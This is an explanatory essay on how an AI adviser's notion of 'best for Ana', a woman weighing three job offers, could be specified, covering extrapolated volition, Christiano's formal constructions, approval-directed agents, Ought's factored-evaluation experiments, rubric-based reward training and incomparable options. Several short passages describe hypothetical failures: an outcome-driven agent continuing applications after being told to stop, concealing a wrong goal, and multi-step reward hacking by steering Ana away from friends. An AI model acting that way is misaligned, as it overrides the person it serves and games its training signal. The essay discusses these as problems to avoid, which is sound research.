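- More knowledge: A friend asks for orange juice, but the fridge contains only lemonade, so you bring lemonade. In Ana's case, suppose the company behind offer B will move its office far from her family next spring, and she doesn't know. Her score for closeness should be 0 instead of 1. With equal weights, B drops from 0.60 to 0.35, behind both rivals.
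- More arguments: Someone bent on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Ana might realise after a few weeks that she wanted free time mostly to recover from dull work, and would need less of it in job C.
- More self-knowledge: Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might drop the cause on seeing how much bitterness lay behind it. Ana might find that she cares about pay chiefly because her brother earns more, and decide that this is a bad reason.

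The last kind is the most contentious because it changes what people want as well as what they believe. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others but really out of hatred. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and if he did, he would be horrified by the killing. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Few would object in this case, but the method has to give Fred's wish to become a different person more authority than his wish to kill.

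Yudkowsky intended this as the goal of a very powerful AI acting for all of humankind, and he added steps for combining the values of people who disagree. Ana's case needs only the part about individuals, along with three rough measures he proposed for how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much the result contradicts itself, as when Ana would regret her choice whether she moved or stayed. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

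### Christiano's formal versions

Indirect specification means defining a goal by a procedure that would produce it. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term is "indirect normativity".) The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives a short form of it in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge world } w \text{ to be, after an idealized process of reflection.}$$

A world here is a whole course of events, so each of Ana's offers could lead to many worlds. The system picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value, $\mathbb{E}[U(w) \mid do(a)]$, where $do(a)$ means that the system takes action $a$.

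Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace the imprecise phrase "an idealized process of reflection" with an exact construction, which has four steps.

1. Specify the person. Record what goes into someone's brain and what comes out, and take the simplest mathematical model that fits the record. The model also determines how the person would respond to situations they never met.
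2. Specify where they deliberate. The modelled person gets a virtual environment, an extremely powerful computer to help them, and centuries in which to think about what is good.
3. Take their output. They could write down a complete utility function, but Christiano pointed out that a single number is enough. The deliberators can use their computer to work out how the real AI behaves, and give a higher number the better it does.
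4. Make that output the goal. The AI tries to make the number as high as possible. It doesn't have to run the centuries of thought, but it does have to reason about how they would end.

The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), which is critical of the construction, compares the outcome of reflection to the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$. That number is definite, though nobody will ever count it. Mathematicians can still estimate it closely, since by a theorem about one in every $9 \times 10^{29}$ numbers of that size is prime. Christiano hoped that an AI could estimate the outcome of reflection too, perhaps by realising that it can watch people or ask them questions, but there is no comparable theorem for a person's reflection.

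Christiano thought the construction was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

In his variant, the person judges actions instead of worlds. *Indirect decision theory* defines $U'(a)$ as how good the person would judge the action $a$ to be after reflection, and the system picks the action with the highest expected $U'(a)$. One reason for the change is that the reflecting person can settle what probabilities to use and exactly what $do(a)$ means, so nobody has to decide these in advance. Another is that worlds are enormous. To judge one properly, Ana might have to think so long that she became a very different person, whereas an action like "accept offer B" is already familiar to her.

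An obvious worry is that she can't judge an action without understanding its consequences. Christiano replied that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If Ana would approve of an offer because of some remote effect that the AI can't foresee, her approval can't guide the AI anyway. He was less sure about another difficulty. An advanced system might have to be built around a goal for the world, and then a score for actions might not be a satisfactory substitute. (Replace the idealized reflection with the person's approval as they are, and the result is close to an approval-directed agent, which belongs to the third view.)

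Christiano later gave two reasons for revising the 2012 construction. First, an AI might be very capable in the world but unable to reason about such an abstract definition. Second, the people in the definition live in circumstances so unlike ours that they might reach bad conclusions, or just different ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report he co-wrote on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, therefore relies on people who could actually come to exist.

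In the revised version, the system predicts many ways Ana's next month could go and what she would be like at the end of each. Today's Ana says which of those future Anas she would most trust to decide for her. The chosen Ana, who has had another month to think, picks among the possible Anas of the month after, and so on. She could also pick somebody else. At each step, the chooser only has to decide whether someone slightly wiser, living in conditions the chooser can understand, is a better judge. After enough steps, the delegates understand the distant future well enough to evaluate it, and their evaluations define the utility function.

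A critic objected that such a chain may lead to people in worlds the AI considers very improbable and has no reason to predict well. Christiano answered that the delegates should be as similar as possible to the people who will really exist. The report adds the safeguard that the person evaluating a future must not be one of the people in it, because otherwise the system could score well by making Ana easy to please. So an Ana who never took offer A has to evaluate the life of the Ana who did. The two may have different preferences, which the report lists as a serious complication.

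### Six answers, most of them deferred

Ana's evaluation function has to settle six things, and this view is clearest about whose judgement counts, which is Ana's at the end of her reflection. The versions differ on whether they rank acts or outcomes, since $U$ ranks whole worlds, including the whole of Ana's life, and $U'$ ranks acts.

Idealizing Ana's information is less simple, because an Ana who knew how every job turned out would judge with hindsight and might choose a reckless move that happened to work. The system doesn't know the outcomes, so it averages over the possible ones. With $U'$, she can decide for herself how much luck should count.

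Ana also decides how to trade off goods, how to treat risk and distant years, and what to say about pairs with no clear ranking. Christiano admitted that leaving so much to later reflection feels like "a bit of a cheat", though he thought the feeling was an illusion. The AI still has to predict consequences, which is hard, and people avoid committing to a theory of choice before they understand it. But if Ana concluded that C was neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good, his definitions couldn't express her verdict, because $U$ and $U'$ return numbers, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

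A defender of this view would want Ana to hear about the office move at once, rather than wait for centuries, because she would obviously want to know. The idea that she needs less free time than she thinks would be offered as an argument, which she may reject. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should go only as far as the friend would readily agree to. If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision, because people extrapolate badly and are too eager to run other people's lives for their own good. Yudkowsky thought that a helper with a genie's powers needs different precautions. In his view, a genie doesn't help Fred if it warns him that his wish is dangerous but grants it after he indignantly orders it to stop arguing.

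### Do different reflections agree?

The centuries of thought have to be simulated in some environment, and the choice of environment may affect the verdict. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hunger makes people think less clearly and act less charitably, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But the capacity to suffer from hunger may be part of why people sympathise with one another, which is a reason to keep it in. Every such decision is partly a moral one, and someone has to make it before the reflection starts. The blog post criticises the construction for replacing "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", a question about which it says nobody has strong intuitions.

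The main proposals differ on whether the person should have company while reflecting. Christiano's modelled person starts with a computer in a virtual environment, whereas Yudkowsky warned against extrapolating the person you would become by making your decisions alone in a padded cell. Ana is deciding how much her family matters to her. A few centuries away from them might well change her answer, and it seems odd to call that change an improvement in her judgement.

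Other people can also distort a person's reflection. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a post about another way of specifying values, suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, particularly the status games they are playing. Some of those games make people want to protect their views from further reflection. If Ana never wants to be argued out of her loyalty to her parents, a long course of arguments goes against one of the values it is supposed to clarify.

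Christiano proposes to handle disagreement by letting reflection continue until it settles. This only requires predicting the conclusions Ana would reach, without a theory of how her mind works. Even according to the critical blog post, a person's moral views might stabilise in the long run.

But a process can settle in a different place each time it runs, as an urn of coloured balls shows. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and you repeatedly draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. In practically every run the share of red balls settles, but chance in the early draws decides where, and every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Reflection could work like this if each hour that Ana spends on one value gives her more reasons to come back to it. Waiting for her views to settle would then give a solution, in Hadamard's terms, but not a unique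 one.

Ana could choose her own idealization instead. Yudkowsky's formula includes the condition that people's volitions be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". This makes the choice less arbitrary, but some version of Ana has to make it. Today's Ana hasn't reflected on how to reflect, and a later Ana's choice would already depend on how she had reflected until then. The 2021 chain starts from today's Ana and moves in small steps, which is probably the best anyone can do, though an early step could still change where the later ones lead.

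Ana's idealized selves at thirty and at sixty may give conflicting advice, a related problem that the philosopher David Sobel called "too many voices". Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. They propose simulating many versions of Ana, starting at different dates and developing along different paths, and letting them vote and trade. This produces an answer, but somebody has to choose the members. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede that if most of Ana's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing at random could give insane versions of her a majority.

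They also say that a parliament only needs to provide evidence of what Ana values, and doesn't have to define it. That makes small errors tolerable. But it also implies that her values are separate from the evidence, which brings back the first view's assumption that they exist before anyone measures them.

### Advice from a stranger

Even if all the reflections agree, Ana might not recognise the person giving the verdict. Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her unfit to judge another. An ideal adviser would have to live through each of Ana's possible careers, forget it before starting the next, and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubted that the adviser would still be sane or a good judge of any of the careers. Each member of the parliament lives only one life, which avoids the amnesia but leaves no member able to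 compare that life with all the others.

Sobel also feared that an adviser accustomed to near-perfection would see the real Ana's life as we might see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that she would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and crazy88 admit that the parliament doesn't clearly solve this problem.

Yudkowsky's partial remedy was to give distant selves more power to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our remote successors will attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He thought we shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Similarly, an adviser could tell Ana that every later version of herself seems to regret C, but shouldn't push her into A for reasons she can't understand. The rule is a sensible precaution, but it gives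 her little help when she has to accept one of three offers and refusing one may be as irreversible as accepting it.

Someone could also have tampered with the reflection. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a brilliant marketer who shows a person a ten-second advert, and five years later that person sincerely believes that paperclips are wonderful. Nothing in their reasoning looks wrong. As a defence, the report proposes considering the many other adverts the person might have seen. They had no strong preference among these beforehand, and after seeing almost any of the others they would think paperclips a bad goal, so the one version of them that loves paperclips shouldn't decide. This method doesn't require anyone to understand how the advert worked.

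The report recognises that averaging can fail too. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the average self would be mad, even though the person breathing ordinary air would be sane. The report proposes trusting the average unless there is a good argument against it, such as that one setting is closest to the conditions people are adapted to. The system therefore needs some idea of which conditions are good for thinking before it can tell which conclusions to trust.

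### A standard nobody can compute

No machine will work through centuries of Ana's thought for every job offer, but Yudkowsky has argued that a definition of this kind is still useful because a programmer who has it knows what to approximate. In a reply to crazy88, he makes the case with chess. He imagines a philosophy student who uselessly advises a programmer to make a chess program play "good moves", meaning wise and well-informed ones. The programmer can do more with a definition based on which positions count as won, even though no computer can search the whole game. Extrapolated volition is supposed to give programmers a similar target for "what is best for Ana".

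The comparison is fair for computing power, but a win at chess has an exact definition, while the description of Ana's reflection still depends on choices about hunger, company and time. Yudkowsky himself thought that turning a messy model of human decisions into coherent advice would take more than adding information to the model and running it forward.

An estimate has to start from what a system can learn about Ana now. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people care about far more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample. He argues that it can do this because values have a rational structure, which lets a system infer some of them from others. If Ana wants to live near her parents because her father is ill, she would presumably also value an employer who allowed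 sudden leave, even if she has never faced that choice. This is a good reason to expect estimates to beat guesswork, but it is weaker support for predicting what she would think after a century, when the values the inference started from may have changed.

A system that can't compute the verdict can still choose by weighing the possible verdicts by their probability. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Ana would end up giving C 0.60 and B 0.56, and a 30 per cent chance that she would decide closeness to family is essential, giving C 0 and B 0.56. The system should recommend B, because B's expected score is 0.56 and C's is only 0.42, even though C scores higher in the more likely outcome. It should recommend C only if it is more than about 93 per cent sure of that outcome.

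This calculation assumes that both possible Anas use the same scale, but a person's preferences don't fix the unit of their utility function. Multiplying the first Ana's scores by more than six would put C ahead without changing either Ana's preferences. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that comparing one person's possible selves in this way raises the same difficulty as comparing the welfare of different people. When uncertainty is extreme, Yudkowsky preferred that the AI leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. An adviser can similarly return the choice to Ana, but her offers will expire while she thinks.

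Errors in the estimate are also hard to detect. Ana can check a system's prediction of what she will think after a week of reflection by reflecting for a week, but nobody can check a prediction of what she would think after several centuries. Accurate short-term predictions are some evidence that the system can make long-term ones, but that evidence gets weaker as the period of reflection gets longer.

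## Third view: judge the answer and its reasoning, not the outcome

A forecast about Ana's life is easier to check than one about centuries of reflection, but it still can't be checked in time to help her. She would have to wait ten years to see how well offer B suits her, and she has to reply to her three employers this month. On the third view, people should judge the recommendation and the reasons for it, which are available when Ana chooses, instead of trying to score outcomes. Ought argues that without quick feedback, one has to evaluate the process that produced an answer and the arguments for and against it.

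Waiting also may not show Ana whether the advice was good. If she takes B and is unhappy at forty, the advice may have been bad, or it may have been good advice followed by bad luck, and she will never know how A would have turned out. An adviser's record over many clients averages out the luck, but slowly. If an adviser's picks turn out well 60 per cent of the time, it takes about 150 clients to show that they do better than a coin toss (using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference). Checking the reasoning can be faster, since a friend might find a false premise in the argument for B in an afternoon.

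Outcomes still matter on this view, as evidence in the arguments that people score. A good argument for a medical treatment, for example, will cite what happened to earlier patients.

### Approval-directed agents

Christiano turned this idea into a design for a machine, the approval-directed agent. For each action it could take, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate that action after considering it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Ana would be the overseer in her case. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* writes $V(a)$ for the rating of action $a$. $V(a)$ is nearly the same as the function $U'(a)$ from the second view, but the article shows how little reflection $V(a)$ might need.

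This is because, as Christiano argued for $U'$, the person judging an action only has to be as wise as the system. Suppose the system must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. People could find out which with unlimited reflection, but the overseers only have to judge which box is more likely to hold it, given the same evidence as the system and at least as much time to think. They might then need only about a week of reflection with AI assistants instead of centuries. Real people could do that, and their ratings could serve as training examples.

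If an outcome-driven agent's goal is a high score for Ana's satisfaction in ten years, lowering her expectations works as well as finding her a better job. An approval-directed agent would lower her expectations only if it predicted that she would rate this highly after considering it. If Ana tells the system to stop sending applications, but it calculates that she would be better off if it continued, an outcome-driven agent has a reason to continue, while an approval-directed agent stops because she would disapprove of being ignored.

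Christiano also expected mistakes in the set-up to do less damage with this approach. If an overseer rates proposals carelessly, the assistant will make only a weak effort to help, and the overseer will probably notice. A slightly wrong goal for the world can lead a system to work hard towards the wrong result and give it an incentive to conceal this.

The system's choice still depends on how Ana rates the offers. Suppose it thinks A's employer has a 90 per cent chance of being sound, which would make A worth 0.60 to her, and a 10 per cent chance of being about to collapse, which would make A worth 0. Offer B is worth 0.55 either way. The system also expects that Ana would know which case she was in after looking into it. If she rates the best option 1 and everything else 0, A's expected rating is 0.90 and B's is 0.10, so the system accepts A. If she rates each offer by its worth, A's expected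 rating is 0.54 and B's is 0.55, so it accepts B. (Christiano's example is a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapse.) She could instead base her ratings on what the system knew when it chose, but then she would have to weigh the chance of collapse herself, and her ratings would still have to reflect how much better one option is than another. A utility function measures the same thing, so using approval doesn't entirely avoid the first view's problem.

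*Abstract approval-direction* acknowledges two difficulties with using real people's ratings. A week of assisted reflection may not inform the raters well enough, and a system that searches hard for proposals they approve of may find some that distort their judgement as soon as they read them.

A more recent training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA), relies on the same kind of approval. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner of Google DeepMind about it. Training rewards each action according to whether a person thinks it is generally a good thing to do, not for what it leads to later, so any foresight has to come from the person. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes actions now that set up a high score several steps later. For example, a system that Ana scored on her satisfaction next year could raise its score by steering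 her away from friends with better jobs. Under MONA, that step would be rewarded only if somebody thought it was a good one.

### Eye surgery or glasses

The quality of an approval-directed agent depends on its overseer. An approval-directed chess program would play the moves its overseer thinks are good, even if it could find better ones. The research organization Ought designed factored evaluation, which breaks a hard question into easier ones, to help people judge answers they couldn't assess unaided.

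In Ought's example, a patient is choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One expert advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because the money and time saved over ten years will make up for the cost. The patient can't tell at first which expert deserves the reward, but can find out as follows.

1. Split the main question into three. What factors matter? How do surgery and glasses compare on them? Given those comparisons, what should the patient do?
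2. Take the question about factors and collect rival answers. One list begins with appearance and effectiveness, the other with fraud and mutations. The patient still can't judge between them.
3. Split that question again. Which factors come up in the ten most relevant Reddit posts, and which does the most recent clinical trial mention?
4. Check the answers at this level. If one expert reports that the posts discuss appearance, cost and complications, and another reports fraud and cancer risk, anyone can read the posts and reward the accurate summary.
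5. Pass the verdicts back up. The checked summaries show which list of factors is better. That list and the checked comparisons then help the patient decide which expert gave the better advice.

An expert who expects this treatment has a reason to give sound top-level advice, because unsound advice should fail at a lower level. But reading the posts shows only that a summary is faithful to them, not that the people who wrote them were right or cared about the same things as this patient.

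The last of the three questions in step 1 also differs from the other two, because two patients with the same eyes and the same facts can reasonably disagree about whether getting rid of glasses is worth a small risk to their sight. Factored evaluation can give both of them reliable comparisons, but they still have to decide how much each comparison matters. Ana is in the same position once she knows what each job offers.

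### Ought's experiments

Ought tested the approach on people because language models in 2019 couldn't yet answer complex questions. It gave the experts a text that the judge never saw, so that they would know more than the judge. One text was the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. The experts gave one answer on each side, and the judge had to decide whether the project could have worked. The judge could ask subquestions, such as what the best argument for the first answer was and how strong it was. A new judge, who saw only one subquestion and the experts' answers to it, then chose between those answers or split the subquestion further.

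Ought (2020) published results from a simpler version with fixed arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence offered for it. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

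People who saw only the claims were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 per cent for true and false claims alike. With the full arguments, the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, or 69 per cent. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. This is roughly the pattern Ought wanted, because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

However, Ought chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Under two other rules it reports, accuracy fell to 59 and 55 per cent, and rejecting every claim would have scored 51. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Accuracy was 65 per cent for arguments without the layer of subclaims, and it isn't clear from the data whether the extra layer helped.

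The questions about the texts had right answers, which an expert who had read the whole review could supply. The experiment is therefore weak but favourable evidence about the factual parts of Ana's decision, such as whether an employer's accounts support the claim that its jobs are secure. It provides no evidence about how to weigh a secure job against a meaningful one, because no judge had to weigh anything on someone else's behalf. Ought planned to move on later to questions about what people should do or would like to do.

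One of the claims did concern a person's attitude, namely that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. Together, the subclaims seemed to support this, but the reviewer was actually pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice the difference. An adviser who infers Ana's wishes from scattered remarks could make the same mistake, and would have no complete review to check the result against.

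### Scoring advice with a rubric

Human judges are too slow to score every answer during training, but a language model can do the scoring with a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the method, requires a rubric's criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and open to independent checking. The finest-grained rubrics consist of yes-or-no items, some about the final answer and others about the steps that led to it. Items about the steps suit the third view particularly well because they can catch a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning.

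Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, give a typical scoring formula. Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ and a verdict $b_i$, which is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. An ordinary program can settle items such as a word limit. For the rest, a judge model (a language model in the role of examiner) reads the question, the answer and the criterion, and returns the verdict. The score of answer $o$ to question $q$ is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

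$$r(q, o) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,b_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose two systems advise Ana. The first writes: "Take offer B. It pays the least of the three, but you will have plenty of free time and be near your family. You won't regret it." The second writes: "If the four things you listed matter equally, B is slightly ahead, although it pays the least. If meaning matters twice as much to you as each of the others, C is better. Before you decide, ask B's employer whether the office is likely to move." Here is a five-item rubric with the verdicts a judge model might return.

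| Criterion | Weight | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one offer clearly | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the main drawback of the leading offer | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains what change in Ana's priorities would change the result | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Identifies a fact worth checking first | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids claiming to know how she will feel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | **0.50** | **0.70** |

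The second answer wins because it meets criteria worth 7 of the 10 points. If a clear recommendation had a weight of 6 instead of 3, the first answer would win by 0.62 to 0.54. Someone tired of deliberating might well prefer those weights.

None of the five items concerns whether B is the right job. The first system would have received the same score if it had recommended A and named A's main drawback. This is deliberate, because the third view was meant to avoid having to know which job is best, but it means a high score reflects only the quality of the advice, whether or not the recommended job is the right one.

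To turn scores into training, developers have a system write several answers to each question and compare them with one another. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimization, each answer gets an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one system had written both answers to Ana, the mean would be 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.10, so the second answer would get +1 and the first −1. In practice the groups are larger. Over many questions, the system learns to write whatever the judge model gives credit for. (That creates an opening for answers that satisfy the items without being any better.)

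Li and colleagues used a variant of this method with rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Language models drafted criteria with the help of a sample answer, merged the drafts, then compared pairs of strong answers to find harder criteria. Medical and writing questions averaged more than 30 criteria each. After training on these rubrics, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, improved from 22.8 to 69.3 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, by then no longer its newest model, had scored 67.2.

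But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the test resembles the training. The results in science are more mixed. The version trained on science rubrics beat GPT-5 by 86.2 to 77.6 on ResearchQA, which had also supplied some of the training questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with definite right answers, it improved by about 20 points but still lost to GPT-5 by 58.5 to 85.7. With a much weaker judge model, reinforcement learning alone brought the HealthBench score to 60.3 instead of 66.2.

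### Rubrics from recorded preferences

Someone still has to decide which criteria belong in a rubric. Several groups in 2026 tried to derive them from records of which of two answers people preferred. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One writes a rubric for a question, and the other, the judge, uses it to choose between two answers. The rubric writer gets a reward only if the judge's choice matches the recorded preference. The judge gets a reward for the same match, plus a smaller one for going through the criteria properly. The researchers hold one model fixed while they train the other, because each learns from the other's output and needs it to be stable.

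Their system averaged 74.8 across a set of benchmarks, or 76.2 when five judges voted. An earlier system with separately trained parts scored 70.1 without voting. On a creative writing test new to all the systems compared, their system picked the preferred text 63.2 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the rubrics left out much of what readers like in writing.

These rubrics distinguish hard rules from principles. When one user asked whether a thumb war is violent, one of the two answers discussed armed conflict without mentioning thumbs. A hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars eliminated that answer before tone or balance was considered. Ana could also use a hard rule, such as requiring any recommended job to be near her parents.

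In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to giving each answer its own score, because a 0.7 on one question then has to mean the same as a 0.7 on another. In their system, the judge model lists the differences between two answers, then writes criteria to fit them. It compares the answers on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a weighted average of these scores determines the better answer. The system averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks, compared with 86.1 for a version that scored answers one at a time and 84.3 for the best conventional reward model.

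Jia and colleagues improved the written guide the judge model follows to make criteria, without training the model itself. They tried out edits and kept those that increased agreement with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The revised guide raised the score on one benchmark, RewardBench v2, from 85.4 to 90.7. So the wording of a guide that Ana would probably never read could affect which advice she gets.

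Making new criteria for every pair could also bring back the cycle in which no offer is best, since a different good may stand out in each comparison. During training, Jia and colleagues compare every answer in a group with one randomly chosen member. This always produces an order, but choosing a different member could change it.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a related method to generated images. A model writes a rubric to explain why people preferred one image to another, and a second step keeps the rubric only if applying it produces the same preference. Using the rubrics increased accuracy, measured as agreement with human preference labels, by 1.7 to 6.3 points.

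A high score on the preference benchmarks means that a system agrees with recorded preferences or, in some of the tests, with a record of which answer followed explicit instructions. None of the benchmarks tracks what happened to people who followed the preferred advice, so a high score doesn't show that their lives were better. The benchmarks also don't test whether what people approve of at the time matches what they value later.

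The derived criteria may not be the reasons behind the preferences. Suppose people picked longer answers because they took length as a sign of effort. A rubric that rewards "thoroughness" would reproduce many of their choices and receive a high reward in training. Ana might accept the criterion as sensible without suspecting that it came from a preference for length.

### Can a judgement be taken apart?

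Factored evaluation and rubrics both assume that the parts of a judgement contain enough information to settle the whole, but Ought found cases where they didn't. One review conveyed approval of a film through a paragraph describing the heroine's day, which included a racist at the nursing home, a truck belching smoke in traffic and a stranger spoiling the plot of her book. No single sentence conveyed that approval. In another review, the words "kids" and "brats" made a group of activists sound like high-school students. Remarks throughout the review showed that they were immature adults, but no short quotation could correct the impression.

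Ana's reasons could work the same way. Offer C might appeal to her because of how the work, the town and the people fit together, and a list of separate advantages could miss that. Ought replies that larger arguments would leave room for such nuances, which is plausible for the film reviews. A rubric can also include an item for each important combination, but 30 yes-or-no items already form 435 pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, Gupta and others found that it is hard to approximate complex standards of quality with fixed rubrics. The remaining option is a broad item such as "fits the kind of life Ana wants", which avoids splitting the judgement into parts but leaves the judge model to answer Ana's original question.

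Errors can also build up over many steps. Suppose a judge correctly passes a sound step 90 per cent of the time. If every step must pass, a sound four-step argument passes 66 per cent of the time, and a 20-step one only 12 per cent. If five judges decide each step by majority vote and their errors are independent, the 20-step argument passes about 84 per cent of the time. But people often miss the same thing, and a majority vote won't correct a mistake that most of the judges share. When Ought examined nine false claims that had got through, it found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

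Rubrics handle individual errors better, because a wrong verdict on one item changes the score only by that item's share of the weight. But strengths can outweigh a fatal flaw. An answer that invented offer B's salary could still do well on all five of Ana's items. A hard rule against false statements would fix this, and a program or a careful reader could often enforce it without knowing anything about Ana's values.

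The objection that matters most for Ana is that setting a rubric's weights requires the kind of standard she lacked. She turned to the third view because she couldn't say how to weigh pay against meaning, and now somebody has to decide how to weigh a clear recommendation against an honest account of what it depends on. A defender can fairly reply that the new weights are easier to set, because nearly everyone wants advisers to get the facts right and admit what they don't know, whatever they want from a job. The weights are also written down, so Ana can object to them, which she couldn't do with the numbers inside a reward model.

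This reply works as long as the answers differ in quality. A rubric can rule out advice that is false, evasive or badly argued, which may be most of the bad advice Ana would otherwise get. But if one adviser makes an honest, careful case for B, another makes an equally good case for C, and both meet every criterion, they tie. Somebody could break the tie by adding a criterion, such as "gives enough weight to family", but they would have to decide how much weight is enough.

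## Fourth view: there is no complete standard before the choice is made

On the fourth view, Ana's values rule out some offers but don't rank all the rest, and she settles part of what counts as best for her by choosing. So when two careful advisers make equally good cases for B and for C, there may be no criterion that decides between the offers, whereas a defender of the third view has to look for one.

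Three arguments lead to this view, and people often treat them as one. Some philosophers argue that two options can lack a ranking even when Ana knows everything about both. Another argument is that a job may change Ana so much that she can't know beforehand what it will be worth to her. Many psychologists think that people form some of their preferences while they answer questions about them. Someone can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, and each has different implications for how an AI adviser should behave.

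### A raise that settles nothing

Suppose Ana has compared B and C for a week and finds neither better. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that it doesn't follow that they are equally good. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out her argument in steps. In Ana's case, let B+ be offer B with €500 more a year.

1. B is neither better nor worse for her than C.
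2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than C, because €500 doesn't settle whether to live near her family or do more meaningful work.
4. If B and C were equally good, anything better than B would be better than C, including B+.
5. So B and C are not equally good, and neither is better.

This is the small-improvement argument. Chang calls the relation between B and C parity, and she thinks the two can still be compared. A terrible version of C, with a cruel manager and hardly any pay, is plainly worse than B. If that job improved a little at a time until it became C, it would be odd for one small improvement to leave Ana unable to compare it with B.

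A single utility function can't represent Ana's judgements. Since neither B nor C is better, it must give them the same number. It must also give B+ a higher number than B, and therefore a higher number than C, which contradicts the third step.

Adding a threshold $t$ to the single function, so that an option counts as better only if it scores more than $t$ higher, works for one raise but not for two. Suppose a second raise makes the job better again, but still not better than C. Each raise must add more than $t$, so the two add more than $2t$. But B must score within $t$ of C both with and without the raises, so those two scores can't differ by more than $2t$. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a threshold of this kind for people who can't tell similar options apart. For options that are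 truly incomparable, it represents the person with several utility functions at once.

Ana's interview produced one set of weights, and a slightly different set put C first. Suppose both are reasonable ways to weigh her goods, and €500 adds 0.04 to a job's pay score.

| Weights (pay, free time, family, meaning) | A | B | B+ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
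| 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

If "better" means a higher score on both rows, Ana's judgements are all consistent. B+ is better than B, but neither is better or worse than C. B would need a raise of more than €2,000 to score higher than C on both rows. Offer A scores lower than B and C on both rows, so she can drop it. But no offer is at least as good as every other, so her problem doesn't meet the first condition for being well-posed, that a best option exists.

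Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) adopts a model of this kind from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. When the same two rows stood for a system's uncertainty about Ana, it made sense to average them, and C won. If both rows are permissible, the average is just a third set of weights, not a better estimate of anything.

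### Ignorance or vagueness?

A defender of the first view can explain Ana's reaction by saying that one job may be better, but she doesn't know which, and €500 is too little to change that. Chang replies with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters. A diner tries both and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream would make the pie tastier, but still not tastier than the sorbet. The diner is the authority on what tastes good to them, so Chang concludes that they aren't missing any information.

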